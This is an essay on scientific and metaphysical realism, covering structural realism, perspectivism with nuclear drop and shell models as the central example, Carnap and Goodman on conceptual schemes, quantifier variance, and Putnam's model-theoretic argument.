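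Worrall concluded that we should believe what theories imply about structure and stay agnostic about what has that structure. James Ladyman and Steven French went further and proposed that structure is all there is. Both views are realist, since the structure doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions.

The view fits mathematical physics best. In chemistry, for example, no neat equation connects the phlogiston theory of burning with the oxygen theory that replaced it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The lasting structure of a theory is also easier to identify after its replacement has arrived than before. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that someone who knew only the structure of the world would know little more than how many things it contains.

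Structural realism also gives an incomplete answer to the quantum example. Everett's interpretation and de Broglie and Bohm's theory share the equation for the wave, so a structural realist can believe the equation and suspend judgment about the particles. But the theories also differ on whether Vera's measurement had one result or two, which looks like more than a difference over the hidden nature of whatever the equation describes.

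## Perspectivism about scientific knowledge

Structural realists look for the part of science that will survive every change of theory. Bernard Williams described a more ambitious ideal in his 1978 book on Descartes. He argued that if knowledge is of a world that is there anyway, there should be a way of representing that world, which he called the absolute conception, that depends as little as possible on who is representing it. This conception would leave out "grass is green", because "green" means little to creatures without eyes like ours. It could include the wavelengths grass reflects, which investigators quite unlike us might still discover. It would also have to explain more local views, including why grass looks green to people.

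In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel described how someone might approach this ideal. We start with a view of the world, then step back and form a new view that includes ourselves and our old view among the things it describes. Nagel thought this gives us real knowledge, but that this knowledge can never be complete because it leaves out what an experience is like for the person who has it.

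Williams himself saw that it is hard to describe the world that is there anyway. If we use the terms of current science, we seem to give just one more representation of it. If we call it "whatever our representations are about", we say almost nothing. He hoped to avoid both problems by identifying which of our beliefs depend least on our point of view. Perspectivists doubt that any scientific beliefs are independent enough for this. They hold that scientific knowledge is always from some perspective but is still knowledge of the world.

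### Colour vision as a model for science

Ronald Giere, whose *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) began the current debate, took colour vision as his model. Most people have three types of cone cell in the eye, each sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. If L(λ) is the strength of the light at wavelength λ and Sᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of cone type i, that type's response is

Rᵢ = ∫ Sᵢ(λ) L(λ) dλ.

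The eye thus reduces a spectrum to three numbers, and two lights with the same three numbers look the same. Light of a single wavelength can look yellow, and so can a mixture of red and green light that contains none of that wavelength. Many birds have four types of cone, so a bird may tell apart two lights that look the same to us. Most mammals have two, so a dog may confuse lights that look different to us.

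Giere thought none of these ways of seeing gives the uniquely correct colours. Colour comes from an interaction between light and a visual system, but it is not arbitrary, because someone can be wrong about whether two samples match for a given kind of eye.

Giere extended the comparison to instruments and then to theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes his example of brain imaging. A CAT scanner uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays and shows its activity. Theories are also selective, since scientists build models that resemble the world in the respects that interest them. He therefore preferred to say that a model is similar to its target rather than true of it, and wrote that for a perspectivist "truth claims are always relative to a perspective".

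The scanner example does not support so strong a claim. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, points out that a description of part of the truth is compatible with a description of the whole. A description of the front of a house doesn't conflict with a description of the back. Even facts about colour vision can be stated so that they are true for everyone. "These two lights match for people with three normal types of cone" is as true for a bird as for us, although the bird sees two colours. To challenge realism, a perspectivist needs successful descriptions that seem to contradict each other.

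### The nucleus as a drop and as shells

Nuclear physics has the standard example. An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, together called nucleons. In the liquid drop model of 1935, physicists treat it as a drop of electrically charged fluid. Its binding energy, the energy needed to pull all the nucleons apart, is then roughly

B = 15.8A − 18.3A^(2/3) − 0.714Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − 23.2(A − 2Z)²/A,

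where A is the number of nucleons, Z is the number of protons and the unit is a million electronvolts (MeV). The first term is there because nucleons attract their neighbours. The second corrects for those at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third allows for the electrical repulsion between protons. The last term, which lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ, comes from quantum theory and has no counterpart in a drop of water.

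The formula explains why splitting uranium releases energy. If a uranium nucleus with 92 protons and 144 neutrons divides into equal halves, the halves together have more surface than the original, which takes about 182 MeV to create. But their protons are further apart, which releases about 365 MeV. The other two terms don't change, so the split releases about 183 MeV, close to the roughly 200 MeV physicists measure.

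The drop model does not explain why some numbers of nucleons are special. Maria Goeppert Mayer recalled in her *Nobel Lecture* that nuclei with 50 or 82 neutrons were more abundant than any reasonable continuum theory could explain. Nuclei are unusually stable when they have what physicists call a magic number of protons or neutrons: 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or, for neutrons, 126.

The shell model, which Mayer and Hans Jensen developed independently in 1949, explains them. As Johnson (2004) describes it, each nucleon moves independently in a potential well that all the others produce together. Quantum theory allows only certain energy levels in the well, and each level has room for a limited number of nucleons. In a simple well, the levels form groups that are full at 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112, so only the first three magic numbers come out right. Mayer and Jensen added a strong spin–orbit force,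 which makes a nucleon's energy depend on whether it spins in the same direction as it orbits. This force lowers one large level from each later group, so that it fills just after the group below. These levels hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 nucleons, and the missing numbers follow:

20 + 8 = 28, 40 + 10 = 50, 70 + 12 = 82, 112 + 14 = 126.

Each model succeeds where the other fails, and they seem to describe different objects. Molecules in a drop constantly collide with their neighbours, whereas nucleons in shells cross the nucleus almost undisturbed. Margaret Morrison, who made the case prominent among philosophers, counted more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible with one another.

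### Chakravartty's dilemma

A perspectivist might say that the nucleus is a drop from one perspective and a set of shells from another. Chakravartty notes that this could mean either that we can't know any facts beyond how things are from a perspective, or that there are no such facts. Giere and a fellow perspectivist, Paul Teller, told him that they preferred something like the first claim. Only the second would help someone who denies that there is a way the world fundamentally is.

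His argument against both claims amounts to a dilemma. The first possibility is that the models describe different dispositions of one object, that is, how it would behave in different circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt, and nobody concludes that salt is both soluble and insoluble. Water flows like a continuous medium and spreads a dye like a collection of particles. In the same way, a nucleus could be disposed to stretch and split like a drop when a neutron hits it, and to hold its fiftieth neutron much more tightly than its fifty-first. These facts hold from every perspective, so a perspectivist who accepts them is an ordinary realist.

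If instead the models really do conflict, they can't all be true, so they can't all be knowledge. Someone might reply that reality itself contains the conflict, but Chakravartty doubts that anyone could make sense of a world made of such "Frankenstein facts".

Treating the models as descriptions of dispositions works well for water, because chemists also know what lies behind its behaviour. Water consists of molecules, and the continuous model is an approximation. Chakravartty doesn't think we always need such an explanation, since we can know how something behaves without knowing why. That seems right, but it limits how far his argument supports metaphysical realism. Vera and Otto already agree about how space has behaved in every experiment so far. Even if they knew all of its dispositions, they might still not know whether it has grains.

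Morrison drew a different conclusion from the models of the nucleus. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a classical object, but physicists know it is a quantum one, so she thought the model could only be a useful instrument. The shell model is quantum mechanical, but it also fails for some nuclei. She concluded that perspectivism about such models amounts to instrumentalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she assumes the nucleus has definite properties whatever model anyone uses, which Giere would probably not accept. But a perspectivist who rejects that assumption is claiming more than that our knowledge is limited, and needs a reason to think the nucleus lacks such properties.

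### How physicists connect the models

The two models conflict less than they appear to. Nucleons attract one another strongly, like molecules in a drop, but a collision between two nucleons would have to knock both into unoccupied states. In an undisturbed nucleus the nearby states are full, so most collisions can't happen and each nucleon moves almost freely. Physicists also use the models together. Uranium usually splits into unequal pieces, which they explain by adding the effects of shells to the energy of the drop.

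Recent calculations connect the shells to the underlying forces. In *From spin to pseudospin symmetry*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from realistic forces between nucleons and varied the resolution, which is the amount of short-distance detail included in the description of those forces. One of their examples was tin-132, which has 50 protons and 82 neutrons. At high resolution, the calculated proton energies had a large gap at 34, which is not a magic number. As the resolution fell, that gap gave way to gaps at 28 and 50. The spin–orbit effect on one pair of levels grew by 80% between two of the resolutions they compared, or by 52% when they included more of the ways nucleons influence one another. Much of the growth came from forces that act among three nucleons at once.

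The energy of a single proton in the nucleus therefore depends on the resolution the physicist has chosen. The energy of the whole nucleus in its lowest state, which experimenters can measure, does not. This gives the perspectivist something, because it would be a mistake to ask for the proton's one true energy, much as it would be to ask for the one true time between two distant flashes. But Ding and colleagues used equations to get from one resolution to another, and the choice of resolution expresses no opinion about nuclei. The result counts against reading the shell picture as a literal record of what each proton is doing. It also makes it hard to maintain that drops and shells belong to separate realities. (The calculation treats nucleons as points and ignores the quarks inside them, so it isn't a fundamental description either.)

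### Massimi's perspectival realism

Michela Massimi has tried to combine realism with perspectivism. For her, a perspective is larger than a model. It is the practice of a scientific community at a particular time, including its claims, the instruments and theories it uses to reach them, and the principles by which it judges those methods reliable. In her 2022 book, whether a claim is true depends on how the world is, and only its justification depends on a perspective. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning metals release a substance called phlogiston. They may have had good reasons by the standards of the time, but on this view their claim was false even then.

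In *Perspectival modeling*, Massimi (2018) replies to the charge that perspectivists must accept contradictions. She thinks the charge depends on a demanding assumption, that each model is supposed to match the essential properties of its target. On that assumption, a model of the nucleus as a drop would contradict a model of it as a set of shells. But scientists also use models to find out what is possible. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, build models of particles that may not exist and use the results of collisions to rule many of them out. If they ruled out every candidate, they would still have learned something about the world, even though none of the models described anything real.

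In the book, Massimi also applies this idea to the nucleus. She treats what scientists infer from such models as conditional claims, for example, that if a heavy nucleus behaves like a charged drop, it will release energy when it splits. People working with other models and instruments can then test the claim. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her view, Newton and a present-day particle physicist both want precise results but would disagree about how precise is precise enough. A claim that met the standard in Newton's time has to meet it again as later scientists apply it, so no community can certify its own claims permanently. Scientists can make these assessments without judging from outside every perspective.

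This is a plausible account of how scientists check one another's work, but it is less clear that it solves the problem of the nucleus. Exploring possibilities describes a search for unknown particles well, but physicists already know that nuclei exist and want to find out what they are like. Once a conditional claim has passed its tests, one can still ask what about the nucleus makes it true.

The review *Perspectival Realism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises a related objection, that Massimi's view is realist only to the extent that it isn't perspectival. She holds that nature has regular dependencies, such as the way cathode rays bend in a magnetic field, that don't change with anyone's perspective. The objection seems right, but it is a problem for her only if she needed a position halfway between realism and its rivals. Someone can consistently hold that justification depends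 on a perspective and truth does not.

Mazviita Chirimuuta suggests that touch is a better model for scientific knowledge than vision, because feeling an object means acting on it. Ana-Maria Crețu has objected that in some sciences, such as parts of astronomy, scientists don't seem to act on what they study. Hasok Chang goes further than Massimi and argues that what exists is itself perspectival, since we can think about nature only through one set of concepts or another. His argument is a form of conceptual pluralism, and the fact that scientists use many models is not enough to support it.

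### Perspectives and priors

A perspective resembles a prior in that nobody can investigate anything without one, and people who start from different ones may reach different conclusions. But a perspective also includes a community's instruments, concepts and standards, which a prior leaves out. The instruments determine which data the community gets, whereas Bayes' rule applies once the data are in. The concepts determine which hypotheses its members can state. No physicist in 1900 could have given odds on the shell model, because nobody had yet thought of neutrons, and physicists did not invent the hypothesis by updating old credences. The standards determine when a measurement is good enough to count as evidence.

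People can therefore share a perspective and have different priors, as Vera and Otto do. Massimi doesn't count metaphysical beliefs as part of a scientific perspective, though she grants that they may influence which claims a community accepts. Otto's odds of a thousand to one might well be such a belief, in which case perspectivism does little to explain why he and Vera disagree.

Chakravartty's later work contains something closer to a prior. *Subatomic Particles, Epistemic Stances, and Kantian Antinomies* (Henschen 2021) attributes to him the view that how far people should go beyond observation depends on their epistemic stance, a set of policies about which risks of error to accept. He allows that opposed stances can be rational as long as each is coherent, much as a subjective Bayesian does with priors. But a stance is not a credence, and it isn't true or false. Someone with an empiricist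 stance would probably decline to give odds on grains too small for instruments to resolve. Vera and Otto are both willing to give odds, so they may share a stance as well as a perspective.

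## Whether what exists depends on a conceptual scheme

Chang's view that what exists depends on our concepts belongs to a longer debate about language. Carnap held that when people begin to talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers, they adopt a linguistic framework, a set of rules for forming and testing sentences about those things. He called a question internal if people ask and answer it by these rules. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal, and we can answer it with arithmetic. So is "Did King Arthur actually live?", which historians investigate. An external question is about whether the whole system is real, for example whether there really are numbers.

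As an internal question, "Are there numbers?" is trivial, since five is a number. Philosophers who argue at length about it must mean something else, and Carnap thought they had never managed to explain what. He couldn't think of any evidence that both sides would accept as relevant. In his view, that left only the practical question of whether to use the framework, which depends on how useful it is. Adopting a framework is neither true nor false, and even great usefulness would not be evidence that the things it refers to are real.

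One of his examples resembles the dispute about grains. Physicists use real numbers as coordinates for points of space. Every measurement gives a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers), so no experiment would conflict with a rule allowing only rational coordinates. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which is not rational, so under that rule physicists would have to give up ordinary geometry. They use the real numbers mainly because the mathematics is simpler. Otto therefore can't argue that space is continuous just because physicists describe it with continuous coordinates.

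But Otto's belief is about space, not coordinates. To show that it has no content beyond a choice of language, Carnap would have to rely on his demand for evidence that both sides accept as relevant, which is a form of verificationism and has the difficulties already described. Quine also rejected the distinction between the two types of question, because he saw no sharp line between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it. If a language has one word, "thing", for everything, then "Are there numbers?" means "Are any things numbers?", just as "Are there black swans?" means "Are any things black swans?"

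Philosophers still disagree about what Carnap meant by a framework. Eklund takes a framework to be simply a language, such as English. Broughton (2021) disputes this interpretation in *Carnapian frameworks*. If Eklund is right, Carnap's distinction gives little support to the idea that existence is relative. The meaning of "there are swans" depends on the language, but given its English meaning, its truth depends on whether swans exist.

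### Goodman's many versions

Goodman went further than Carnap and denied that there is a ready-made world for frameworks to describe. "The sun always moves" and "the sun never moves" can each be right within its own system. Goodman thought that saying the sun moves relative to one frame but not another describes the systems of description more than the sun, and that no one can say how things are apart from every frame. He thought nothing worth arguing about would remain if we took away everything that depends on a system of description, including kinds, order, motion and rest.

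Nelson Goodman did not accept every version of the world as right. A version has to be consistent, for instance, and fit with other things we accept. But he said that people make worlds by making versions. People made the Big Dipper by grouping certain stars together, and he thought they had made the stars in a similar way, by choosing where to draw boundaries. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that this confuses making a description with making the thing described. The objection seems right. Grouping seven stars explains why there is a Big Dipper, but not why there are stars. And even if nobody can describe the sun without using some system, it doesn't follow that the system produced the sun.

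### Three objects or seven

Putnam looked for two descriptions that were both complete and correct but that a realist would have to regard as incompatible. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a bag holds three coins and nothing else. Suppose they are a nickel, a dime and a quarter, and ignore the fact that coins have parts of their own. Otto looks in and counts three objects. Vera accepts mereology, a theory of parts and wholes that the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski developed. In its standard form, any objects whatever make up a further object, their sum. She therefore counts seven:

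n, d, q, n + d, n + q, d + q, n + d + q

Here n, d and q are the nickel, dime and quarter, and n + d is the object made up of the nickel and the dime. Each coin is either in a sum or not, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. One of these contains no coins, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7. With ten coins, Otto would count ten objects and Vera would count 1,023.

Putnam concluded that there is no correct number of objects until someone settles how to use words like "object" and "exist". After that, the answer is not a matter of choice, so anyone who used the words as Otto does and counted four would be wrong. A realist might reply that there is one world, like a sheet of dough, which Vera and Otto cut up differently. Putnam answered that Vera and Otto will also disagree about how many parts the dough has.

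The simplest explanation is that Otto and Vera mean different things by "object". Otto means things like coins, and Vera also means sums of them. Both then say something true, as Jack and Jill did about the martini, and nothing about the bag depends on a scheme. They can also agree on a fuller description. Otto accepts that there are seven ways to choose one or more of the coins, and Vera accepts that only three of her seven objects are single coins. Warren (2014), in *Quantifier Variance and the Collapse Argument*, proves more generally that a theory on which nothing has parts is equivalent to a standard theory of sums, provided the first theory's language includes plural expressions. Where Vera says that one sum is part of another, Otto says that these coins are among those.

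But Vera and Otto can have this dispute without the word "object". Vera can say that there is something in the bag that is not the nickel, the dime or the quarter, and Otto can deny it. If they mean different things, the difference must be in the meaning of "there is", one of the most basic expressions in logic.

Van Inwagen thinks one of the descriptions must be false. One says that a world contains three things without parts "and nothing else", and the other adds four more things, so he regards them as "straightforwardly incompatible". His own view departs from ordinary counting, because he argues in *Material Beings* (1990) that things make up a larger thing only when their activity constitutes a life. On this view, there are cats but no coins.

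His objection assumes that both people use "there is" in the same sense. Whether they do depends on what Otto would say after Vera explained what she meant. If he said he had no objection to her way of counting, they had only been using words differently. If he insisted that there are no sums, in her sense of "there are", they disagree and at least one of them is wrong. Neither case requires existence to be relative to a scheme.

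### Geometry without points

Putnam's other main example was geometry. One can treat space as made of points and define a region as a set of them, or start with regions and define a point as a series of ever smaller regions that close in on one place. Both methods work, but it seems a point can't be both a basic thing without parts and an infinite collection of regions.

Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, study the similar case of points and lines. They agree with Putnam that the rival geometries are equally correct, but argue that this does not undermine realism. A geometry with four points, A, B, C and D, illustrates the argument. One line passes through each pair of points and contains no others, so there are six lines: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Someone whose theory mentions only points will count four things, and someone whose theory mentions only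 lines will count six.

The person who starts with points can construct the lines in three steps:

1. Form every ordered pair of points. There are 4 × 4 = 16.
2. Discard the four pairs that contain the same point twice, which leaves 12.
3. Treat two pairs as the same thing if all their points lie on one line. AB and BA then count as one, so the 12 pairs become six lines.

The person who starts with lines can take ordered pairs of lines that meet and treat two pairs as the same if they meet at the same place. The 24 pairs then become four points.

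Logicians call two theories definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's terms in a compatible way. The miniature geometries fail this older standard, because such definitions can't turn four things into six. In *Morita Equivalence* (2015), Barrett and Halvorson argue that the older standard is too strict and examine a looser one that also lets a theory define new kinds of thing, by steps like those above. By the looser standard, geometry with points, geometry with lines and geometry with both are equivalent. So people who speak only of lines just haven't introduced a word for points, and aren't denying that points exist.

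The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this argument and also applies it to points and regions, where it may not always work. *Against Pointillisme about Geometry* says only that one can often recover the points from regions, provided the regions have enough structure. Someone might also accept all the theorems and still ask whether points or lines are more fundamental.

This kind of equivalence would not dissolve the dispute about grains. The same paper mentions a rigorous quantum theory, set in a discrete space, that is empirically equivalent to the usual one (it leaves out relativity), so theories like Vera's and Otto's might make identical predictions. But suppose Vera thinks the whole universe contains a finite number of grains. Forming pairs of them, discarding some and merging others will always leave her with a finite number of things, however many times she repeats the process. Otto's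 continuous space has infinitely many points, so definitions of this kind can never turn her theory into his. By Barrett and Halvorson's looser standard, the two physicists therefore hold different theories, even if no experiment could ever show which is right.

### Many meanings of "there is"

Eli Hirsch has developed the idea that people like Vera and Otto mean different things by "there is". Logicians call expressions like "there is" and "every" quantifiers, and Hirsch calls his view quantifier variance. It holds that quantifiers could have many meanings, all equally good for describing the facts. In *Quantifier Variance*, Hirsch and Warren distinguish modest and strong forms of the view. Roughly, the modest form holds that different meanings are possible, and the strong form adds that none of them is privileged.

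Hirsch considers himself a realist. He thinks our choice of language determines what we mean by "exist" but not what exists. To find out whether a dispute is merely verbal, he asks how each side should interpret the other, assuming that people usually speak truly in their own language. Vera would say "There are seven objects in the bag" exactly when Otto would say "There are three", so Otto should interpret her as saying the same thing he does in different words.

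He treats the dispute over how people persist through time the same way. Some philosophers think a person has temporal parts, so that Monday's Vera and Tuesday's Vera are different parts of one person who extends through time. Others think Vera is wholly present each day. But whenever the first group says "Monday's part of Vera is tired", the second can say "Vera is tired on Monday".

John Hawthorne and Eklund object that to understand a language, one must be able to say what its words stand for. Philosophers who don't believe in temporal parts can't say what "Monday's part of Vera" stands for, since they think there is no such thing. Hirsch can reply that translating whole sentences is enough to show that the other side speaks truly. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how those sentences get their meaning from their words.

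Other critics have tried to refute quantifier variance by logic alone. Let ∃ᵥ be "there is" in Vera's sense and ∃ₒ be "there is" in Otto's, and let F(x) mean that x consists of exactly two coins. The collapse argument goes as follows:

1. ∃ᵥx F(x). Vera says there is such a thing.
2. F(s). We give one such thing the name s.
3. ∃ₒx F(x). From a statement about a named thing, the usual rule for "there is" lets Otto infer that there is something of that sort.

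Otto would then have to accept Vera's sums. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two quantifiers seem to mean the same thing after all.

Warren replies that the argument can be read in two ways. If it concerns a single language that contains both quantifiers, and the rules for each apply to every name, then it is sound, but it shows only that the quantifiers can't differ in that combined language. Hirsch's claim was about two separate languages. If the argument concerns those, step 3 fails, because s is a name in Vera's language and Otto's rule applies only to names in his own.

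This reply is convincing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. It also fits Halvorson's (2016) point in *Quantifier variance without collapse* that we shouldn't expect formal logic to easily refute such an imprecise thesis. Critics have since devised a different version, the semantic collapse argument, which Warren answers in *Quantifier Variance, Semantic Collapse, and “Genuine” Quantifiers*. But even if quantifier variance is consistent, one of the possible quantifier meanings might be better than the others.

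### One best meaning

Sider thinks that "there is" can carve at the joints, just as "green" does, and that it has a single best meaning, which fits the world's own structure. He considers whether some things make up a further thing to be as substantive a question as whether there is life on other planets. If "there is" means something else in ordinary English, he proposes that philosophers agree to use it with the best meaning and continue the debate in that language. In that language, Vera and Otto could not both be right about the bag.

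Nobody can observe which meaning is best, so Sider recommends trusting the vocabulary of our most successful theories, and he prefers theories that need fewer undefined terms. He once argued that any collection of things makes up a further thing. He later argued that nothing has parts, partly because that view doesn't need the notion of a part.

This method is hard to apply when each theory can be translated into the other. Otto can do without "part", but to express everything Vera says he has to talk about several coins at once, which one might count as an extra undefined notion. Whether his theory is simpler depends on how one counts notions, much as the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for.

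A preference for one of these theories therefore has to come from a prior, because each observation is just as probable whichever meaning of "there is" is best. Suppose someone halves the probability of a theory for each undefined term it needs, and thinks Otto's theory needs one fewer than Vera's. They will start with odds of two to one in Otto's favour and keep those odds whatever they observe. The choice between "green" and "grue" also depends on a prior, but the emeralds first examined after the New Year will show which prediction was right, whereas no observation of the bag will favour either theory. Hirsch would add that the two theories are two ways of stating one hypothesis, so they can't be given separate credences.

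Sider could reply that everyone relies on preferences of this kind. Physicists did so when they rejected absolute rest, and they did not conclude that its existence depends on their preferences. This is a good reply to someone who argues that facts are relative because justification is. But it gives little reason for confidence in any particular answer about the coins, since it equally supports whichever answer one's own preference for simplicity favours.

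### Whether there is an answer at all

Mark Balaguer disagrees with both Hirsch and Sider. In *Metaphysics, Sophistry, and Illusion* (2021), he argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether there are composite objects, or abstract objects such as numbers. For abstract objects, he asks what a world would have to be like to contain things outside space and time. The arrangement of matter doesn't answer this, because it could be the same whether or not there were numbers. Our use of language doesn't answer it either, because we have never settled what would count as such a thing existing. Balaguer concludes that there is no fact about which possible worlds contain abstract objects, and so none about whether ours does.

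Imagine two bags with the same three coins in the same positions, and suppose that sums of coins exist in one but not in the other. It is hard to say how the bags would differ. Hirsch thinks that Vera and Otto each speak truly in their own language. Balaguer claims that even if they meant the same thing by "there is", nothing would make either of them right. His view is non-factualism rather than relativism, because he doesn't think that sums exist relative to anything.

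A realist can answer that the bags differ only in that one contains sums and the other does not. That is uninformative, but existence may be too basic to explain in other terms. Many believers in sums would also say that the bag without sums is impossible, because sums must exist wherever their parts do. Balaguer doesn't accept this necessity, since "there are three coins and nothing else" doesn't contradict itself. If Sider is right, the world's structure could give "there is" a definite meaning even where our use of it does not. Balaguer's argument is therefore strongest for someone who already doubts that the world has such a structure.

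His argument is much less persuasive when applied to grains. Balaguer leaves questions about the physical world to science and thinks they have factual answers. Even if no experiment could detect grains, we can say what a world with them would be like. If Vera is right and grains are about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, a length of one metre can be halved only about 116 times before the pieces are the size of a single grain, whereas if Otto is right it can be halved without limit.

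## Putnam's argument that an ideal theory cannot be false

Vera and Otto can disagree about grains only if the word "grain" picks out a definite kind of thing. Putnam came to think that metaphysical realists could not explain how any word does this. He had been a metaphysical realist himself, but in December 1976 he told the American Philosophical Association that the position was incoherent.

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) imagined a theory with every virtue except perhaps truth. It is consistent, predicts every observation correctly, and is as simple, elegant and plausible as anyone could wish. A realist has to allow that even this theory might be false, because the world doesn't depend on our standards for theories. We might all be brains in a vat, for instance, with a computer supplying our experiences. Or, if the two hypotheses about grains are empirically equivalent, the ideal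 theory might describe space as continuous when it is really grainy. Putnam attacked this consequence of realism, arguing that it makes no sense to suppose an ideal theory false.

### Changing what words refer to

Putnam's argument relies on logicians' treatment of languages as systems of symbols that mean nothing until someone interprets them. An interpretation specifies a domain, the collection of things the language is about. It assigns a thing to each name, a set of things to each predicate such as "is a cat", and a set of ordered pairs to each relational expression such as "is on". An expression's reference is what it stands for. Logicians call an interpretation a model of a theory if it makes every sentence of the theory true.

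Suppose a world contains only a cat named Felix, a mat and a cherry. Felix is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. Now suppose we change what every word refers to by replacing the cat with the cherry, the cherry with the mat, and the mat with the cat.

| Expression | Usual reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the cherry |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "is a mat" | the mat | the cat |
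| "is a cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | the pair (cat, mat) | the pair (cherry, cat) |

"Felix is on a mat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to the cherry, "mat" applies only to the cat, and "is on" applies only to the pair (cherry, cat). "Felix is a cherry" is still false, because "cherry" now applies to the mat and not to the cherry.

Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. Let π be the replacement rule, x the thing a name usually refers to, and X the set a predicate usually refers to. Because π never sends two things to the same thing,

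π(x) belongs to π(X) exactly when x belongs to X,

where π(X) contains whatever π puts in place of the members of X. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and the same reasoning covers pairs. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts. Sentences with "every" and "there is" are also safe, because π rearranges the domain without adding or removing anything. There are six ways to arrange three objects, so the usual interpretation has five rivals. With ten objects it could have more than 3.6 million.

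Putnam had an answer to the objection that "is on" now refers to an arbitrary pair and would give the wrong results if Felix moved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defined two properties, being a cat\* and being a mat\*, such that in the actual world cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*, but in every possible world "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true exactly when "a cat is on a mat" is. So even someone who knew which possible circumstances would make the sentence true couldn't tell from this whether "cat" refers to cats or to cats\*.

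This argument is about reference. False sentences stay false under the new interpretation, so it doesn't yet follow that an ideal theory must be true.

### Making a theory true

Putnam reached that conclusion using a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "every" and "there is". According to the theorem, a theory has a model if no contradiction follows from it.

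Take a theory that is plainly false of the world with the cat, the mat and the cherry. According to this theory, there are exactly three things, one of them is a ghost, the ghost haunts each of the other two, and nothing else haunts anything. We can make it true in three steps:

1. Find a model. The theory is consistent, so it has one. We can use the numbers 1, 2 and 3, let "ghost" refer to 1, and let "haunts" refer to the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3).
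2. Match the numbers with things in the world: 1 with the cat, 2 with the mat and 3 with the cherry.
3. Transfer the references. "Ghost" now refers to the cat, and "haunts" refers to the pairs (cat, mat) and (cat, cherry).

The theory is now true of a world without ghosts, and any other three things would have worked too. Putnam applied this method to the ideal theory, assuming that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory is right about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains that the theory then has models of every infinite size, by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. One of these models has as many members as there are things in the world, so we can match the two as before.

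To ensure that such an interpretation gets observations right, Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, held fixed what words like "red" and "touches" refer to among the things people can observe. The ideal theory already describes those things correctly, so it has a model that contains them and leaves their descriptions unchanged. Only the rest of the references vary. This model passes every observational test and makes the whole theory true, and Putnam could not see what else an interpretation would need to be the intended one.

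Newman's objection to structural realism, originally aimed at Bertrand Russell, anticipated this argument. If we replace "is a ghost" in the ghost theory with "has some property", and "haunts" with "bears some relation to", we are left with the claim that there are three things, that one of them has some property the others lack, and that it bears some relation to the other two that holds in no other case. If any set counts as a property and any set of pairs counts as a relation, this is true of any three things, so we learn only how many things there are. Structural realists therefore have to say more about which relations they mean.

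The number of things in the world also limits Putnam's argument. Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that an ideal theory could still misdescribe a finite world as infinite. If the universe consisted only of a finite number of grains, Otto's theory would be false even by Putnam's standard, because it requires infinitely many points. If there were infinitely many grains, Otto's theory could come out true, but only because "point" would refer to something other than points of continuous space. Vera's theory might also come out true on its own interpretation. That would make meaning relative, but not to either physicist's prior.

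### Whether a constraint is just more theory

The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam had helped develop causal accounts of reference, but he answered that adding one to the ideal theory "is just adding more theory". The sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" also has to be interpreted, and an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries can make it true too by assigning some strange relation to "cause".

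Michael Devitt and Lewis think this answer misunderstands the reply. They require an interpretation to assign to "cat" the things that actually cause people to use the word, not just to make a sentence about causes true. Suppose a cinema admits only people over eighteen. A twelve-year-old doesn't meet the requirement by using "eighteen" to mean ten, even though "I am over eighteen" is then true in his language.

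Set theory seems to provide a clear case of the difference. One can prove in it that the real numbers are uncountable, meaning that they can't be paired off with the whole numbers. Yet by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, set theory (if consistent) has a model with only as many members as there are whole numbers. "The real numbers are uncountable" is true in this model only because the model leaves out the pairing that would show otherwise. A realist can say that the model makes the sentence true without containing anything uncountable. But Putnam concluded that no axioms can determine what we mean by "set", so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

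Michael Resnik identified a principle that Putnam's answer needs. Whenever a model meets some condition, the theory must contain a sentence that expresses the condition, so that making the theory true is enough to meet it. This principle is false. One counterexample is the condition that a model makes all the theory's sentences true. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, so such a theory has no sentence that expresses this condition. An interpretation could therefore make the whole theory true, including the claim that words stand in the right causal relation to things, even if they do not.

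Most philosophers seem to agree with Lewis and Resnik, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Barry Taylor (2006) and Tim Button (2013) have defended Putnam's answer in detail, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether they succeed. A critic can always ask realists to show that the words they use to state a constraint have definite references, and realists can reply only with more words. Lewis grants that nobody can win a debate on these terms but adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". He seems right that the realist's account could still be true, though it is fair to ask what the constraint is.

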